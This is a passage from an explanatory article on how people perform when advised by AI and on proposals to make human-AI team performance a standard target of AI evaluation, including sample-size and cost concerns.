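By that test, the results for people who receive advice are unimpressive. In the crowdworker data, people who thought their advice came from an AI were more accurate than the advice itself by 0.9 points on paintings and 0.6 on income, but less accurate by 1.8 points on cities and 2.5 on sarcasm. The law students scored one point higher than their assistant. These studies are too few and too different to yield a general success rate, but in all of them people fell well short of what a perfect chooser could achieve with independent errors.

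Formulas did better, at least in the neuroscience task, where adding an expert improved every team of models. One likely reason is that a formula's weights for each partner are fitted to bias-free labels, while the crowdworkers never found out whether they or the advice had been right. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, people learned to distrust a misleading assistant only when they saw the right answers. Showing people the bias-free label on some practice items may improve a team more than a better AI would, though none of these advice studies tested that.

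### Testing people and AI together

In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that the performance of human-AI teams should become a standard target of AI evaluation. They argue that benchmarks that pit AI against people neglect skills such as asking good questions and admitting uncertainty, and encourage developers to build replacements for human workers. They also cite evidence that the most accurate AI is not always the best partner, because people may struggle to predict when it will fail.

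They propose starting with cheap tests of the AI alone, then tests with simulated partners, and finally tests with real participants only for systems close to deployment. A pilot could use real software problems to compare programmers alone, AI alone, the two working together live, and the two taking turns. It would record how many problems each arrangement solves and how long that takes, whether people accept the right suggestions, and how well they program without help before and afterwards.

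The main objection to these tests is that they require ethical approval, participants and time. In the court trial, reliably detecting a one-point difference between 92.7% and 93.7% would require roughly 10,000 independent judgments in each condition, and the trial had about 1,400. Comparing both conditions on the same cases reduces that number, but not enough to make the tests routine. Larger collections do exist, such as Microsoft's *Hybrid Hiring* (2022), which contains 38,400 human judgments about real job candidates across seven conditions.

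Kulveit and colleagues reply that researchers could share platforms and recruit through crowdsourcing. They suggest using simulated partners only for early screening, because these probably understate people's biases, tiredness and variety. That caution is justified, since language models often predict that people will act more rationally than they do. People also differ in how well they work with AI, so a team's score partly reflects who took part.

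Reactions to advice also go out of date. If the school replaces its AI, the new one will make different mistakes and express its confidence differently, so the old before-and-after records may no longer apply. The judges' unaided predictions and the exam results remain valid, so a benchmark builder can collect a large set of them once and use it to estimate how much each new AI could add. The builder can then run the more expensive sessions with advice only for the AI systems that look worth adopting.
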